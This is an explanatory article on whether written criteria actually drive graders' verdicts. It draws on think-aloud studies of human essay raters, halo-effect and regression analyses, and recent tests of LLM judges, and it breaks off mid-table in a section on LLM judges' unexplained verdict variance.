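# Do criteria written before a verdict constrain the verdict? Evidence from human graders and AI judges

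## What it means for criteria to constrain a verdict

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work. Each criterion states a standard, such as "the essay supports its claims with evidence". Many rubrics also describe each score level or give some criteria more weight than others. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and employers use them to rate job candidates. Judges in court do something similar when a legal test lists factors they must consider. Recently, AI developers have also given rubrics to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, so that one model, called an LLM judge, can score another's answers. Developers use the LLM judge's verdicts to compare AI systems and as a training signal called rubric-based reward.

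A verdict is the overall decision, which may be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between candidates. People write criteria in advance because they expect them to shape the verdict. But someone can also reach a verdict in some other way and then use the criteria to justify it, and the finished score sheet can look the same in both cases. Whether criteria constrain a verdict is therefore a question about what caused the verdict.

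### Ways of scoring

In analytic scoring, the grader scores each criterion separately and then combines the scores, usually with a formula. In holistic scoring, the grader gives the whole work one score. According to Sadler's *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), universities mostly graded holistically until the mid-1990s and have moved steadily toward analytic schemes since. The reformers wanted to make grades less arbitrary and to have graders show the reasons for a grade as they produced it.

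Sadler, who criticizes the change, argues that the two methods would give many works different grades even if graders never made mistakes, because a fixed list of criteria often misses qualities that a reader notices in the whole. He also says that in holistic grading, the overall judgment in principle comes first, and the grader then turns to criteria to explain it.

*LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), describes an LLM judge as a function. Its inputs are the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to judge and sometimes a reference answer. Its outputs are a result, an explanation and suggestions for improvement, but nothing in this scheme guarantees that the reasons in the explanation led to the result. In pointwise evaluation, the judge scores one answer by itself. In pairwise evaluation, it sees two answers and picks the better one. The two modes can conflict.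 For example, a judge may score answer A at 5 and answer B at 4, then fail to prefer A when it compares them directly.

### Three causal pictures

Suppose a grader returns a sheet with a score for each criterion, an overall verdict and a rationale (the stated reasons for the verdict). At least three processes could have produced the sheet.

In the criteria-driven picture, the grader compares the work with each criterion, and the scores produce the verdict. This is the official account of analytic scoring. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is also the usual assumption about LLM judges, then challenges that assumption.

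In the general-impression picture, the grader forms an overall impression of the work, and that impression produces both the criterion scores and the verdict. Psychologists call the effect of an overall impression on separate scores the halo effect. Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994), in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, compared this explanation of halo with two others, that one prominent quality influences the scores on the rest and that raters fail to tell the qualities apart. They designed rating conditions to produce each kind of halo, and the general-impression kind appeared even in the conditions designed to produce the other two. In the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the LLM judges score one criterion at a time, following earlier advice to do so to reduce halo. Separate scoring stops the score on one criterion from influencing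 the next, though a judge could still form the same overall impression each time it reads the work.

In the verdict-first picture, the grader settles on a verdict and then reads the criteria to fit it. The rationale is then a rationalization, because it fits the verdict but did not produce it. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) found something close to this in *Mark my words*, a study in which 12 university lecturers thought aloud while marking. Most reached a holistic decision, and those who used written criteria mostly did so afterwards. *Mark my words* offers a fairly mild interpretation of this, however. Some lecturers consulted the criteria to turn a hunch about the grade band into an exact mark. Constraint can therefore come in degrees, since criteria used this way would have some influence on the mark within the band but little on the choice of band.

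### A worked score sheet

Take an essay and a rubric with three criteria: argument (weight 0.5), evidence (0.3) and style (0.2). The grader scores each from 0 to 10, and the pass mark is 6.5. The sheet comes back with 8 for argument, 7 for evidence and 5 for style, so the total is

0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.1, a pass.

A criteria-driven grader reaches 7.1 by scoring the three qualities and adding up the weighted scores. A general-impression grader feels that the essay is worth about 7, starts each quality at 7, and then adjusts, adding one for a crisp thesis and subtracting two for the typos. A verdict-first grader decides on 7.1 and looks for scores that produce it. Such scores are easy to find, since 17 combinations of whole-number scores give exactly 7.1 under these weights, ranging from 10, 7 and 0 to 5, 10 and 8.

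So a reader cannot tell from the sheet alone which process produced it. Having many sheets helps only somewhat, because scores on different criteria can correlate either through halo or because students who argue well often write well.

An intervention can do better. Keep the essay exactly as it is and swap the weights of argument and style, so that style now counts for half. The same criterion scores now give 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.2, a fail. Ask a fresh but similar grader for the three scores and, separately, for an overall verdict. The pictures then make different predictions:

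| Process | Criterion scores under the new weights | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria-driven | stay at 8, 7, 5 | falls from 7.1 to 6.2 |
| General impression | stay near 8, 7, 5 | stays near 7 |
| Verdict-first | shift to fit, for example to 8, 5, 8 | stays at 7.1 |

In the last row the style score has gone from 5 to 8 without a change to a single word of the essay.

The test works only if the grader gives the overall verdict directly. If a spreadsheet calculates the total, new weights can change it regardless of how the grader judged the essay, so the experimenter has to change the content of a criterion instead. Using a spreadsheet doesn't prevent halo either. If a strong overall impression leads the grader to score every criterion 7, the weighted average is 7 whatever the weights. To detect halo directly, an experimenter can change one aspect of the essay, such as by correcting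 the typos, and check whether the argument score rises along with the style score.

### Responsiveness and cue invariance

V(x, R) is the verdict a grader gives to work x under rubric R. In a pairwise comparison, x is the pair of answers and V is the choice between them. Constraint consists of two properties.

Responsiveness to criteria concerns changes in the rubric. If correctly applying R and a revised rubric R′ to x gives different verdicts, then V(x, R′) should differ from V(x, R) in the direction the revision requires. A counterfactual rubric edit tests this by changing the rubric while holding the work fixed. The swap of weights above is a small example.

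A cue is a feature of the work that the rubric gives no reason to count, such as the author's name or, under most rubrics, the length of an answer. Cue invariance requires that V(x′, R) equal V(x, R) whenever x′ differs from x only in its cues. Whether a feature is a cue depends on the rubric. Typos count in the essay above because its rubric includes style, but without that criterion they would be cues.

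Rewording a rubric without changing its meaning does not change the correct verdict, so it should not change the grader's verdict either. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examines this for LLM judges of AI safety, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which safety judges' verdicts shifted with minor changes in rubric wording. Such shifts show sensitivity to phrasing rather than responsiveness. The direction of change also matters, because a judge could react to the rubric and ignore the work. This is a realistic worry because classifiers that Bagaria and colleagues trained on rubric text alone, without the answers, predicted an LLM judge's pass or fail decisions better than chance. If a criterion is reversed, an essay that met it should go from pass to fail and an essay that violated it should go from fail to pass, so a judge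 that ignored the essays could not get both right.

Neither property is enough by itself. A judge that passes everything is invariant to cues but completely unresponsive to criteria. A grader who applies whatever rubric is in force and then adds one point to any long essay has the opposite problem. When the weights change, this grader's score for a long version of the essay drops from 8.1 to 7.2. The drop is the right size, but the essay should have failed with a 6.2 and passes only because of the point added for length.

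Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, prove a similar point for a closely related pair of properties. They hold the criterion fixed and edit the work. Invariance is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and construct sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits that change it. They construct judges with every possible combination of the two, so a high value of one places no limit on the other. For example, a judge that never changes its verdict has an invariance of 1 and a construct sensitivity of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse.

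Chen and colleagues also tested seven LLM judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits were meaningful. At a matched level of high invariance, the judges kept their verdict under 94.5 percent of the harmless edits but changed it under only 31.9 percent of the meaningful ones. Most earlier tests of LLM judges checked only for unwanted changes in verdict, and these judges would do well on such tests. But construct sensitivity differs from responsiveness to criteria. A judge with a sound built-in idea of what makes a claim excessive could score well on both of Chen's measures without using the rubric in its prompt.

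### Accuracy and agreement are separate matters

Constraint is about how a verdict relates to the rubric, accuracy is about how it relates to the actual quality of the work, and agreement is about how it relates to other graders' verdicts. Researchers report agreement most often because it is the easiest to measure, but an evaluator can agree with experts while ignoring the rubric.

Base rates alone can make a judge's verdicts often agree with the reference labels. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges could spot medical chatbot answers that left out something a patient needed. In the part of their sample drawn from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written criteria, 77 percent of the answers counted as incomplete. A judge that called every answer there incomplete would match the reference label 77 percent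 of the time without reading any of them.

The LLM judges in the study could read the answers, but when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6 percent of cases. In one case, the clinician wanted advice to avoid weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge's objection was the lack of safety warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Matching verdicts are therefore weak evidence of a shared standard. The mismatched reasons don't prove that the judges ignored their rubrics, though, because a rubric that mentions missing content only in general terms doesn't specify which omissions count.

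Consistency is even weaker evidence. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small LLM judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's scores. Better wording may not close this gap. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the rubrics without using human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

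The reverse failure occurs when a judge faithfully follows a bad rubric. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) cites research in which machine-generated rubrics rewarded dishonest answers to tasks that had no solution. A judge that applies such a rubric exactly is fully constrained, but its verdicts are wrong. Sadler's complaint about preset criteria implies the opposite case, in which a teacher who gives credit for a quality the rubric left out is less constrained and may well be more accurate. Evidence that graders depart from their criteria therefore does not by itself show that they grade badly.

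### Who writes the criteria, and when

In all the examples so far, the rubric could have come from someone other than the grader, such as an exam board or a benchmark's designers. But graders also write their own criteria, and LLM judges can too. In one method that DeLucia and colleagues tested, a model first generates a checklist for the specific medical question, and the judge then marks each item as met or not met.

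When graders write their own criteria, the timing matters a great deal. A grader who fixes the criteria, or their weights, before seeing the work has made a pre-commitment and cannot tailor the rubric to that work. The grader can still rationalize a verdict, though, by choosing among the 17 score sheets that add up to 7.1. The criteria may also change during grading. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* describes an earlier finding of "criteria drift" from EvalGen, a tool for building LLM evaluations, whose users changed their criteria as they graded.

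A grader can also write the criteria after reading the work but before announcing a verdict. The rubric is then a function of the work, R = r(x), and the verdict becomes V(x, r(x)). A reader who admired an essay's argument but disliked its style may list argument first and give it half the weight. The reader's opinion of the essay then shapes both the criteria and the verdict, even though the criteria are written first and the verdict is calculated from them. An LLM judge is in the same position whenever its prompt includes the answer and asks for criteria before a score, because it generates the criteria with the answer already in its input.

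An experimenter can separate the two by breaking the link between x and R. To do this, the experimenter replaces the grader's criteria with ones that were written without seeing this essay and that support a different verdict, then asks for the verdict again. If the verdict stays the same, the grader's own criteria were probably not constraining it.

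## Think-aloud and interview studies of people marking essays

Think-aloud studies investigate how graders reach a verdict by having them say whatever comes to mind as they read and score essays. Researchers transcribe the recordings, divide them into units of about one thought each, and code each unit by subject, such as grammar or relevance, and often by what the rater was doing. Because the units stay in order, the codes show what the rater attended to and when, including whether the rater turned to the rubric before or after naming a score. Some researchers also interview raters, asking them to describe their general standards or explain a score they have just given.

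### Four raters and an immigration test

Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, asked what the descriptions in a scoring rubric meant to raters in practice. The raters marked an English test that applicants had to pass to get a special visa, which the Australian government announced in 1993 for asylum seekers already in the country. The writing part had two short tasks. Raters scored each text from 0 to 5 on task fulfilment, conventions of presentation (such as spelling and layout), cohesion and organization, and grammatical control, using a rubric that described every score level.

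Lumley picked four raters from a pool of 65, all of them experienced teachers with a record of consistent scoring. Each scored 24 texts silently, as in a normal session, and then 24 more while thinking aloud. Lumley coded the transcripts with 174 codes, and a second coder agreed with 94 percent of a sample of 300 coding decisions.

The raters worked in three stages. They first read the text and formed an overall impression, commenting on whatever stood out. They then scored the four categories in turn, moving between text and rubric and giving reasons for each score. Finally, they sometimes reviewed the four scores and confirmed or revised them. No rater neglected a category, and 89 percent of the 3,747 comments they made during scoring were about features in the rubric. These figures seem to support the view that criteria largely drive the scoring.

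The criteria seem to constrain raters less when a text fits the descriptions badly. One task asked candidates to describe a house they would like to win in a competition, and some argued instead that they deserved to win it. Lumley describes how all four raters judged two such texts. Rater 1 found the first text completely comprehensible but gave both a 1 for task fulfilment because they did not answer the question. Rater 2 gave the first a 2 and then, after comparing them, gave the second a 3, apparently because it was longer. Rater 3 worried about clarity and did not mention relevance for either text, while Rater 4 objected only to the relevance of the second. The raters' training had covered relevance, and their notes encouraged them to be tolerant about it.

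Rater 1's transcript contains an unusually clear case of a criterion constraining a verdict. She said that a 1 seemed harsh and that the second text should probably get a 2. But she stayed at 1 because the description of that score included the words "entirely inappropriate", which she thought applied.

Rater 3 did nearly the opposite with a very short text on the same topic. The rubric does not mention length or the number of ideas. She found that the text matched the description of a 4 for task fulfilment and said, "I don't know why I wouldn't give it a four." She then went through the other categories looking for somewhere to take marks off. She gave a 4 for conventions of presentation, said the scores felt too high, and cut that 4 to a 3 over a couple of spelling errors, which look to Lumley like a "feeble pretext". Her final scores were two 4s and two 3s. This is close to what a verdict-first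 grader would do, since she changed a category score to suit an overall level she already had in mind.

Lumley concludes that raters have to reconcile their overall impression, the specific features of the text and the wording of the rubric. They try to stay close to the wording, but their first impression strongly influences them, and no rule determines how they settle a conflict. The relationship between the rubric and the quality of the text therefore remains unclear, even though the raters' scores were reasonably consistent, with correlations between pairs of raters from 0.71 to 0.91. In Lumley's view, the rubric mainly gives raters words to justify a score. His sample probably makes conflicts look more common than they are, because he chose texts whose scores a statistical model had flagged as surprising. He expected difficult texts to draw more comments.

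### When raters consult the rubric

Nine experienced teachers of English at two Iranian universities recorded themselves marking student writing with two rubrics, and their timing varied a good deal. One rubric was a holistic scale from IELTS, a widely used English test, which describes nine bands of performance. The other was the ESL Composition Profile, an analytic rubric with separate scores for content, organization, vocabulary, language use and mechanics. Three of the teachers did not use the components of the rubrics at all.

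Of the remaining six, four read the holistic scale before they began marking. The other two chose a band by impression and only then opened the scale to validate their choice. One of these teachers thought an essay was worth a 6, read the description of band 6, and switched to a 7 because the writer's vocabulary was appropriate. The scale changed his score by only one band, and his impression had determined which description he read.

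None of the six teachers left the analytic rubric until after scoring. Four read it through first, and two went back and forth between it and the text for each component. Having to give five separate scores seems to make teachers consult the rubric earlier, but consulting it earlier does not guarantee that it constrains their scores. The teacher who had raised his score from 6 to 7 read only the level of each component that matched his general impression, and this time he revised none of his scores. The teachers also marked the same writing with one rubric immediately after the other, so a verdict reached with the first may have carried over to the second. Their holistic and analytic scores differed significantly, though the size of the difference depends on how a band out of 9 is converted into a mark out of 100.

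Barkaoui (2007), in *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking*, found that four raters marked essays in similar ways with a holistic scale and with one that scored several traits separately. Most of the variation in scores and in how the raters made decisions came from differences between the raters rather than between the scales. The raters also agreed more under the holistic scale, which counts somewhat against the idea that separate criteria make marking more uniform.

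University lecturers often grade without using written criteria. Of the 12 lecturers whom Bloxham and colleagues recorded, four had no written criteria to hand, and two had them but did not use them to decide a grade. Only one looked over the criteria before starting. Five of the six who did use written criteria taught on teacher-education courses. They possibly did so because they knew criteria-based marking from schools or because inspectors examine such courses closely. When lecturers mentioned criteria while still reading, they mostly checked whether the student had included something, without judging how well the student had done it.

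Other students' work also influenced the marks. Two-thirds of the lecturers compared assignments, even though the official guidance is to judge each one against the criteria. After marking a second assignment, one lecturer decided his mark for the first was too low and adjusted the marks to widen the gap, although neither the first assignment nor its criteria had changed. Bloxham and colleagues acknowledge that giving each lecturer two assignments may have encouraged comparison, but Lumley's Rater 2 also compared students' work when the rubric failed to settle her score.

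### Agreement and experience

Raters who follow the same rubric closely should tend to agree, so another approach is to compare raters who agree a lot with raters who agree less. *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols* (Wolfe, 2005) did this with 36 raters from a large writing assessment, divided into three groups of 12 by how well their earlier scores matched other raters' scores. The groups' average agreement coefficients were 0.87, 0.80 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each rater thought aloud while giving holistic scores to 24 narrative essays by tenth-grade students.

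| Average per rater | High agreement | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores announced before finishing an essay | 0.4 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Evaluative comments made while reading | 6% | 31% | 24% |
| Made after reading, before the score | 57% | 34% | 33% |
| Made after the score, to justify it | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| Comments using the rubric's vocabulary | 47% | 34% | 34% |

The remaining evaluative comments concerned how the student could improve the essay. High-agreement raters almost never announced a score early, and they used the rubric's words more often. All three groups mentioned about the same number of qualities per essay. Wolfe suggests that the high-agreement raters had internalized the rubric. That may be right, but they could also have formed similar impressions of each essay and picked up the rubric's vocabulary in training. Lumley thinks training mainly helps raters phrase their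 decisions in the institution's terms.

The small share of comments after the score is weak evidence against rationalization, because Wolfe's codes depend on when a rater announces a score, which may be later than when the rater settles on it. A rater who silently decides on a 4 halfway through an essay, finishes reading, lists its strengths and then says "4" would have all of those strengths coded as comments made before the score.

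Sahan (2019), in *The impact of rater experience and essay quality on raters’ decision-making behaviors*, cautiously suggests that raters rely more on their own judgment and less on the criteria as they gain experience. Sahan recorded 28 raters at Turkish universities as they scored 16 essays with a 10-point analytic rubric. Eleven had little experience of marking such essays, eight had a moderate amount and nine had a lot. Since the study compared different people instead of following the same people over time, the groups may also have differed in other ways.

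The raters also concentrated on style, grammar and mechanics when an essay was weak, and on rhetoric and their general impression when it was strong. Three independent experts had sorted the essays by quality beforehand (Sahan, 2021), so the division did not come from the raters under study. The raters may have sensed an essay's quality early and then thought about the criteria that suited that impression. But weak essays also contain more errors to remark on, so even a rater who applied the rubric evenly would show the same pattern.

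Teachers who mark without an official rubric can still have criteria, which may differ from the ones they say they use. Alghannam (2017), in *Teacher Rating of Class Essays Written by Students of English*, interviewed six university teachers about good writing, recorded them marking their own students' class essays, and interviewed them again right after. In the first interviews the teachers named much the same features of good writing, but they differed more in what they emphasized when marking. All six used about two-thirds of the criteria that appeared in the transcripts, but some favored higher-level qualities and others lower-level ones. They also supported their decisions with information from outside the essay, such as the writer's background, classmates' work and what they had already taught the class.

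The teachers may have reported their standards accurately despite the mismatch. Asking about good writing in general tends to produce general answers, and a particular student's essay may need attention to something the teacher would not list first. The teachers also said they cared more about helping the student than about producing a reliable test score. Still, interviews alone would have made their marking seem more alike than it was.

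### The case for going beyond the list

Departures from written criteria may be a sign of expertise. Besides objecting that fixed lists miss qualities of the whole, Sadler objects to how analytic schemes combine scores. As Bloxham and colleagues relate his argument, criteria merge and interact when an expert applies them, so a simple formula cannot represent how they bear on a particular piece of work. For example, weak organization may hardly matter in a short, forceful essay but ruin a long one, and a fixed weight for organization cannot reflect both. Sadler adds that people who call holistic grading subjective overlook the judgment needed to score each criterion, such as giving an argument 7 out of 10. In notes for a keynote address, he says that analytic methods have weak theoretical support and often produce unsound judgments.

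Bloxham and colleagues defend the lecturers on similar grounds. Students can answer the same question equally well in very different ways, and a list of criteria written in advance is unlikely to cover them all. Lecturers learn standards by marking, seeing colleagues' marks and hearing from external examiners, and much of what they learn is hard to put into words. On this view, a lecturer who grades without looking at the criteria can still be applying standards the whole department shares.

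Rater 3 may have been right to withhold a 4 from the short text, even though the rubric omits length, because a few sentences are little evidence that someone can write English. But the candidate could not have learned of this standard from the rubric, and part of the penalty appeared under spelling in the official scores. If brevity was her reason, saying so openly would have made the verdict more honest and let the test's designers decide whether to add length to the rubric.

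The defense also depends on experts going beyond the list in roughly the same direction. Lumley had picked his four raters for their reliability, but they did not do so on the house texts. *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking* (2015) goes further and argues that university marking decisions are so complex, intuitive and tacit that variation between markers is inevitable. It recommends that universities be open about this with students. If that is right, students have reason to worry about which expert they get, even though expert judgment may catch real qualities that a rubric misses.

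### Whether speaking changes the marking

In all of these transcripts, raters explain themselves to a recorder, which graders rarely do. Researchers ask whether such reports are true and complete accounts of the rater's thinking (veridicality) and whether producing them changes the thinking or the score (reactivity).

In one experiment, 25 novice and experienced raters marked some essays silently and others while thinking aloud, using a holistic and an analytic rubric. Raters' estimated severity in the two conditions correlated at 0.83, so thinking aloud mostly didn't change which raters were strict and which were lenient. But in 10 of the 50 pairings of rater and condition, the rater's severity departed from the statistical model's prediction by enough to be flagged. Chance alone would produce two or three such cases at the conventional 5 percent threshold. The effects also differed from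 rater to rater, which makes them hard to correct for.

The raters always marked silently first, and the essays differed between conditions, so practice or differences between the essays could explain some of this. In interviews, 19 of the 25 said speaking had not affected their scores. Nine said they had been unable to voice all their thoughts, and six of those nine were experienced raters. Part of skilled marking may be too quick or automatic to put into words. If so, transcripts leave out more of the process for the skilled markers whose expertise Sadler defends.

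Some of the side effects are relevant to rationalization. Five raters said thinking aloud led them to explain and justify more, and seven seemed to be aware of an audience, despite instructions to talk as if to themselves. A think-aloud study could therefore record justifications that would not have occurred during silent marking. Thinking aloud could also make raters mark more carefully than usual, and four felt that it had.

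Thinking aloud may also draw markers' attention to small details. Bloxham and colleagues cite an experiment by Lane and Schooler in which people who thought aloud became worse at recognizing deep analogies between stories and focused on surface features. The lecturers in Bloxham and colleagues' own study often remarked on apostrophes, referencing style and layout, but generally tried not to let these affect the grade much. Thinking aloud may have prompted some of those remarks. However, Bloxham and colleagues also cite studies of school examiners in which it had no significant effect on grades. The evidence suggests that the score a marker gives while thinking aloud is usually a fair substitute for one given silently, but the reasons the marker voices may be less typical of silent marking.

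### Whether people can report their own reasons

Even a rater who speaks freely and honestly may not know what produced a score. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People sometimes did not notice what had influenced their response, or noticed it but did not realize it had any influence. A rater might notice that an essay is neatly laid out, for instance, without suspecting that the layout raised the score for argument.

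Nisbett and Wilson argue that people in this position explain themselves using general theories about what would plausibly cause such a response. Their explanations can still be correct when the real influence is easy to notice and is the kind of thing people would expect to matter, but they tend to be wrong when it is neither.

Critics strongly objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of one of the supporting experiments found clear evidence that the subjects did have access to theirs. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the original claims had gone too far. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, whose procedures Lumley and Wolfe followed, defended verbal reports as data when researchers collect them properly. Hurlburt's *Preliminary Comments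 Designed to Suspend* (1990) treats their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of the polarized positions on introspection.

How reliable a report is depends on what people report and when. Saying "I'm reading the second paragraph again" only requires a rater to voice a current thought. Saying "I gave it a 3 because of the spelling" is a causal claim, and a rater can get it wrong even when speaking during the task. Reports given after a task also depend on memory, and in one set of tests they contained substantial forgetting or fabrication on every task. This is a reason to trust interviews less than think-aloud transcripts about the order of events, though Alghannam's interviews could still show what teachers believe about their own standards.

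Even the modest version of Nisbett and Wilson's argument casts doubt on the reasons raters give for their essay scores. The criteria in an official rubric are easy to notice and everyone expects them to matter, so raters would probably cite them just as readily whether or not the criteria had produced the score. We would expect Lumley's figure of 89 percent from raters who follow the rubric, but also from raters who know they must justify their scores by it.

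Transcripts are much better evidence of the order in which raters do things. They can show that a rater named a band before opening the rubric, or compared two essays before changing a mark. That can rule out some explanations, because a description cannot have shaped the first score if the rater had not yet read it in that session and did not already know it. But experienced raters often know the descriptions well enough to use them from memory, so an unopened rubric may still have had some effect.

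Even a reason that a rater gives before a score may not have caused it. In the recording, Rater 3 mentions spelling errors and then lowers her score for conventions of presentation from 4 to 3. To learn whether the errors caused the change, a researcher would have to correct them, keep the text just as short, and see whether similar raters gave it a 4. Lumley likewise acknowledges that his transcripts give no basis for saying what the raters would have decided with a different rubric.

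## Statistical studies comparing stated criteria with the scores given

Statistical studies analyze the scores on many completed grading sheets, so they don't depend on what graders can put into words. Researchers mainly use correlations among the criterion scores, which can reveal a halo effect, and regressions of the overall verdict on those scores. The regressions estimate how much weight each criterion carried and how much of the verdict the criteria leave unexplained.

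### Correlations and the halo effect

Suppose two graders score the same five essays from 0 to 10. They agree on every argument score but not on style.

| Essay | Argument (both graders) | Style, grader A | Style, grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Every column averages 6, and the squared differences from 6 in each column add up to 10. Multiplying each essay's argument and style differences, adding up the products and dividing by 10 gives the correlation between argument and style. The products add up to 5 for Grader A and 9 for Grader B, so the correlations are 0.5 and 0.9.

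Grader B may be scoring style partly by general impression. The teacher in Iran who read only the rubric levels that matched his impression would probably produce a similar pattern of scores. But some of the correlation may arise because the qualities themselves tend to occur together. Psychologists call this part true halo, and the part that the rater adds illusory halo.

A researcher could separate them by having some graders score only argument and others only style. If those scores correlate at 0.5, grader B's 0.9 looks too high. But this comparison tends to exaggerate illusory halo, because random error weakens the correlation between separate graders' scores. If 70 percent of the variance in each set of scores reflects real differences between the essays, an observed 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between the qualities themselves (0.5 divided by 0.7).

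The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's scores for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.51 with those for physique and 0.64 with those for character. Intelligence and leadership might well go together, but a real correlation of 0.51 between intelligence and physique is hard to believe.

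Later researchers found such figures hard to interpret. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reported that psychologists did not fully agree on how to define several measures of rating quality, and agreed even less on which statistics to compute for them. Some critics eventually proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, partly because nobody had found a good way to separate true halo from illusory halo.

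Comparing different raters of the same person avoids part of the problem because the person's real qualities are constant. In one study, raters said how much they liked five people and a week later scored them on 16 traits. Liking correlated modestly with the average trait score for the three people who drew no extreme reactions (0.26 to 0.36) and more strongly for the two who did (0.60 and 0.76).

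Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect* that even this design leaves another explanation open. A football player may admire a hearty manner and a brawny build, while a drama student admires wit and a lean build. If hearty people tend to be brawny and witty people tend to be lean, each student's ratings of likability and looks will correlate even though neither judgment influenced the other.

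In one experiment, 118 students watched a videotaped interview with a Belgian college instructor, who acted warm and respectful of students in one version and cold and distrustful in the other. On an 8-point scale, students' liking for him averaged 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Ratings of his accent also differed. Another 34 students watched the tapes without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions, so his looks had probably not changed.

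When Nisbett and Wilson asked some of the students whether their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings of him, most said it had not. They asked another group whether those other ratings had affected their liking, and students who had seen the cold version said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. These students may have been partly right, if the traits were unattractive. But the experiment shows that a general impression can produce the separate ratings even when raters believe that the separate ratings produced the impression.

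Graders with a rubric may be less vulnerable than these students, who rated what they found appealing without descriptions of each score level to follow. An accent can also really be more irritating when it comes from someone unpleasant. Nisbett and Wilson mention an earlier experiment in which male students rated an essay higher if they thought an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. But that experiment changed a single attribute of the writer rather than the overall impression.

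In student assessment, the halo effect can also spread from one answer to another. Borowiec and Castle (2019), in *Using Rater Cognition to Improve Generalizability of an Assessment of Scientific Argumentation*, describe it as generalizing about a student's performance from the student's other responses. Correlating the criterion scores on a single essay would not detect this kind of halo effect.

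### Stated and inferred weights

Regression can reveal that a grader uses different weights from the ones in the rubric. Suppose a rubric gives argument a weight of 0.7 and style 0.3, and a grader scores eight essays on both and also gives each an overall verdict. Two essays have each combination of criterion scores:

| Argument | Style | Two verdicts given | Verdict under the rubric | Verdict fitted by regression |
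|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 and 5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 and 8 | 5.2 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 and 6 | 6.8 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 and 9 | 8.0 | 8 |

When the argument score rises from 4 to 8, the average verdict rises from 5.5 to 6.5, so the inferred weight of argument is 1/4, or 0.25. When the style score rises from 4 to 8, the average verdict rises from 4.5 to 7.5, which gives style a weight of 0.75. The grader has roughly reversed the rubric's priorities.

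The fitted verdicts each differ from the actual verdict by 1 point. The squared errors add up to 8, and the squared distances of the actual verdicts from their average of 6 add up to 28. The formula therefore leaves 8/28, or 29 percent, of the variation in verdicts unexplained and explains the other 71 percent, a share written as R². No other formula using only these criterion scores could explain more, because essays with identical scores received verdicts 2 points apart. That difference could come from a quality outside the rubric or from inconsistency.

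Psychologists have used this method on human judgment for decades. A 1971 review of regression and related approaches by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein nearly filled a journal issue. Edwards (1971) introduced it enthusiastically in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing*.

*Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* compares inferred weights with the ones people said they used. The inferred weights reproduced people's judgments more accurately, which is partly to be expected because regression picks the weights that fit the judgments best. The two sets of weights led to very similar predictions when people described an essentially linear policy, in which an attribute's importance doesn't depend on the other attributes. The overlap was strikingly lower for people who described policies in which it does. Sadler's expert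 graders would be in the second group if poor organization bothers them only in long essays, so a simple regression might make their stated standards look less accurate than they are.

A mismatch can also arise because "weight" has more than one meaning. A grader who calls style important may mean that bad style would ruin any essay. A researcher may instead measure how much of the variation in verdicts style accounts for, which will be small if all the essays in the sample have similar style.

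The halo effect also makes the inferred weights less reliable. If argument and style scores always rise and fall together, regression cannot separate their effects on the verdict. At a correlation of 0.9, the margin of error on each weight is about 2.3 times as large as with uncorrelated scores.

The most serious limit is that rationalized criterion scores would also produce a good fit. The verdict-first grader picked scores that add up to 7.1, so that sheet fits the rubric's weights exactly. With enough sheets like this, a regression would recover the official weights with an R² of 1, even though the criteria had influenced none of the verdicts. A poor fit is therefore more informative than a good one, though it can have several causes.

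### LLM judges' verdicts and their own criterion scores

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) applied both tools to LLM judges. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 difficult user questions with a baseline model's answers. For each question, the judges compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Every rating used the same five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better".

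The regressions came in a linear version and a version that also allowed curves and interactions between criteria. The second explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more of the variance. Its unexplained shares were large for most judges:

| Judge | Share of the verdict unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
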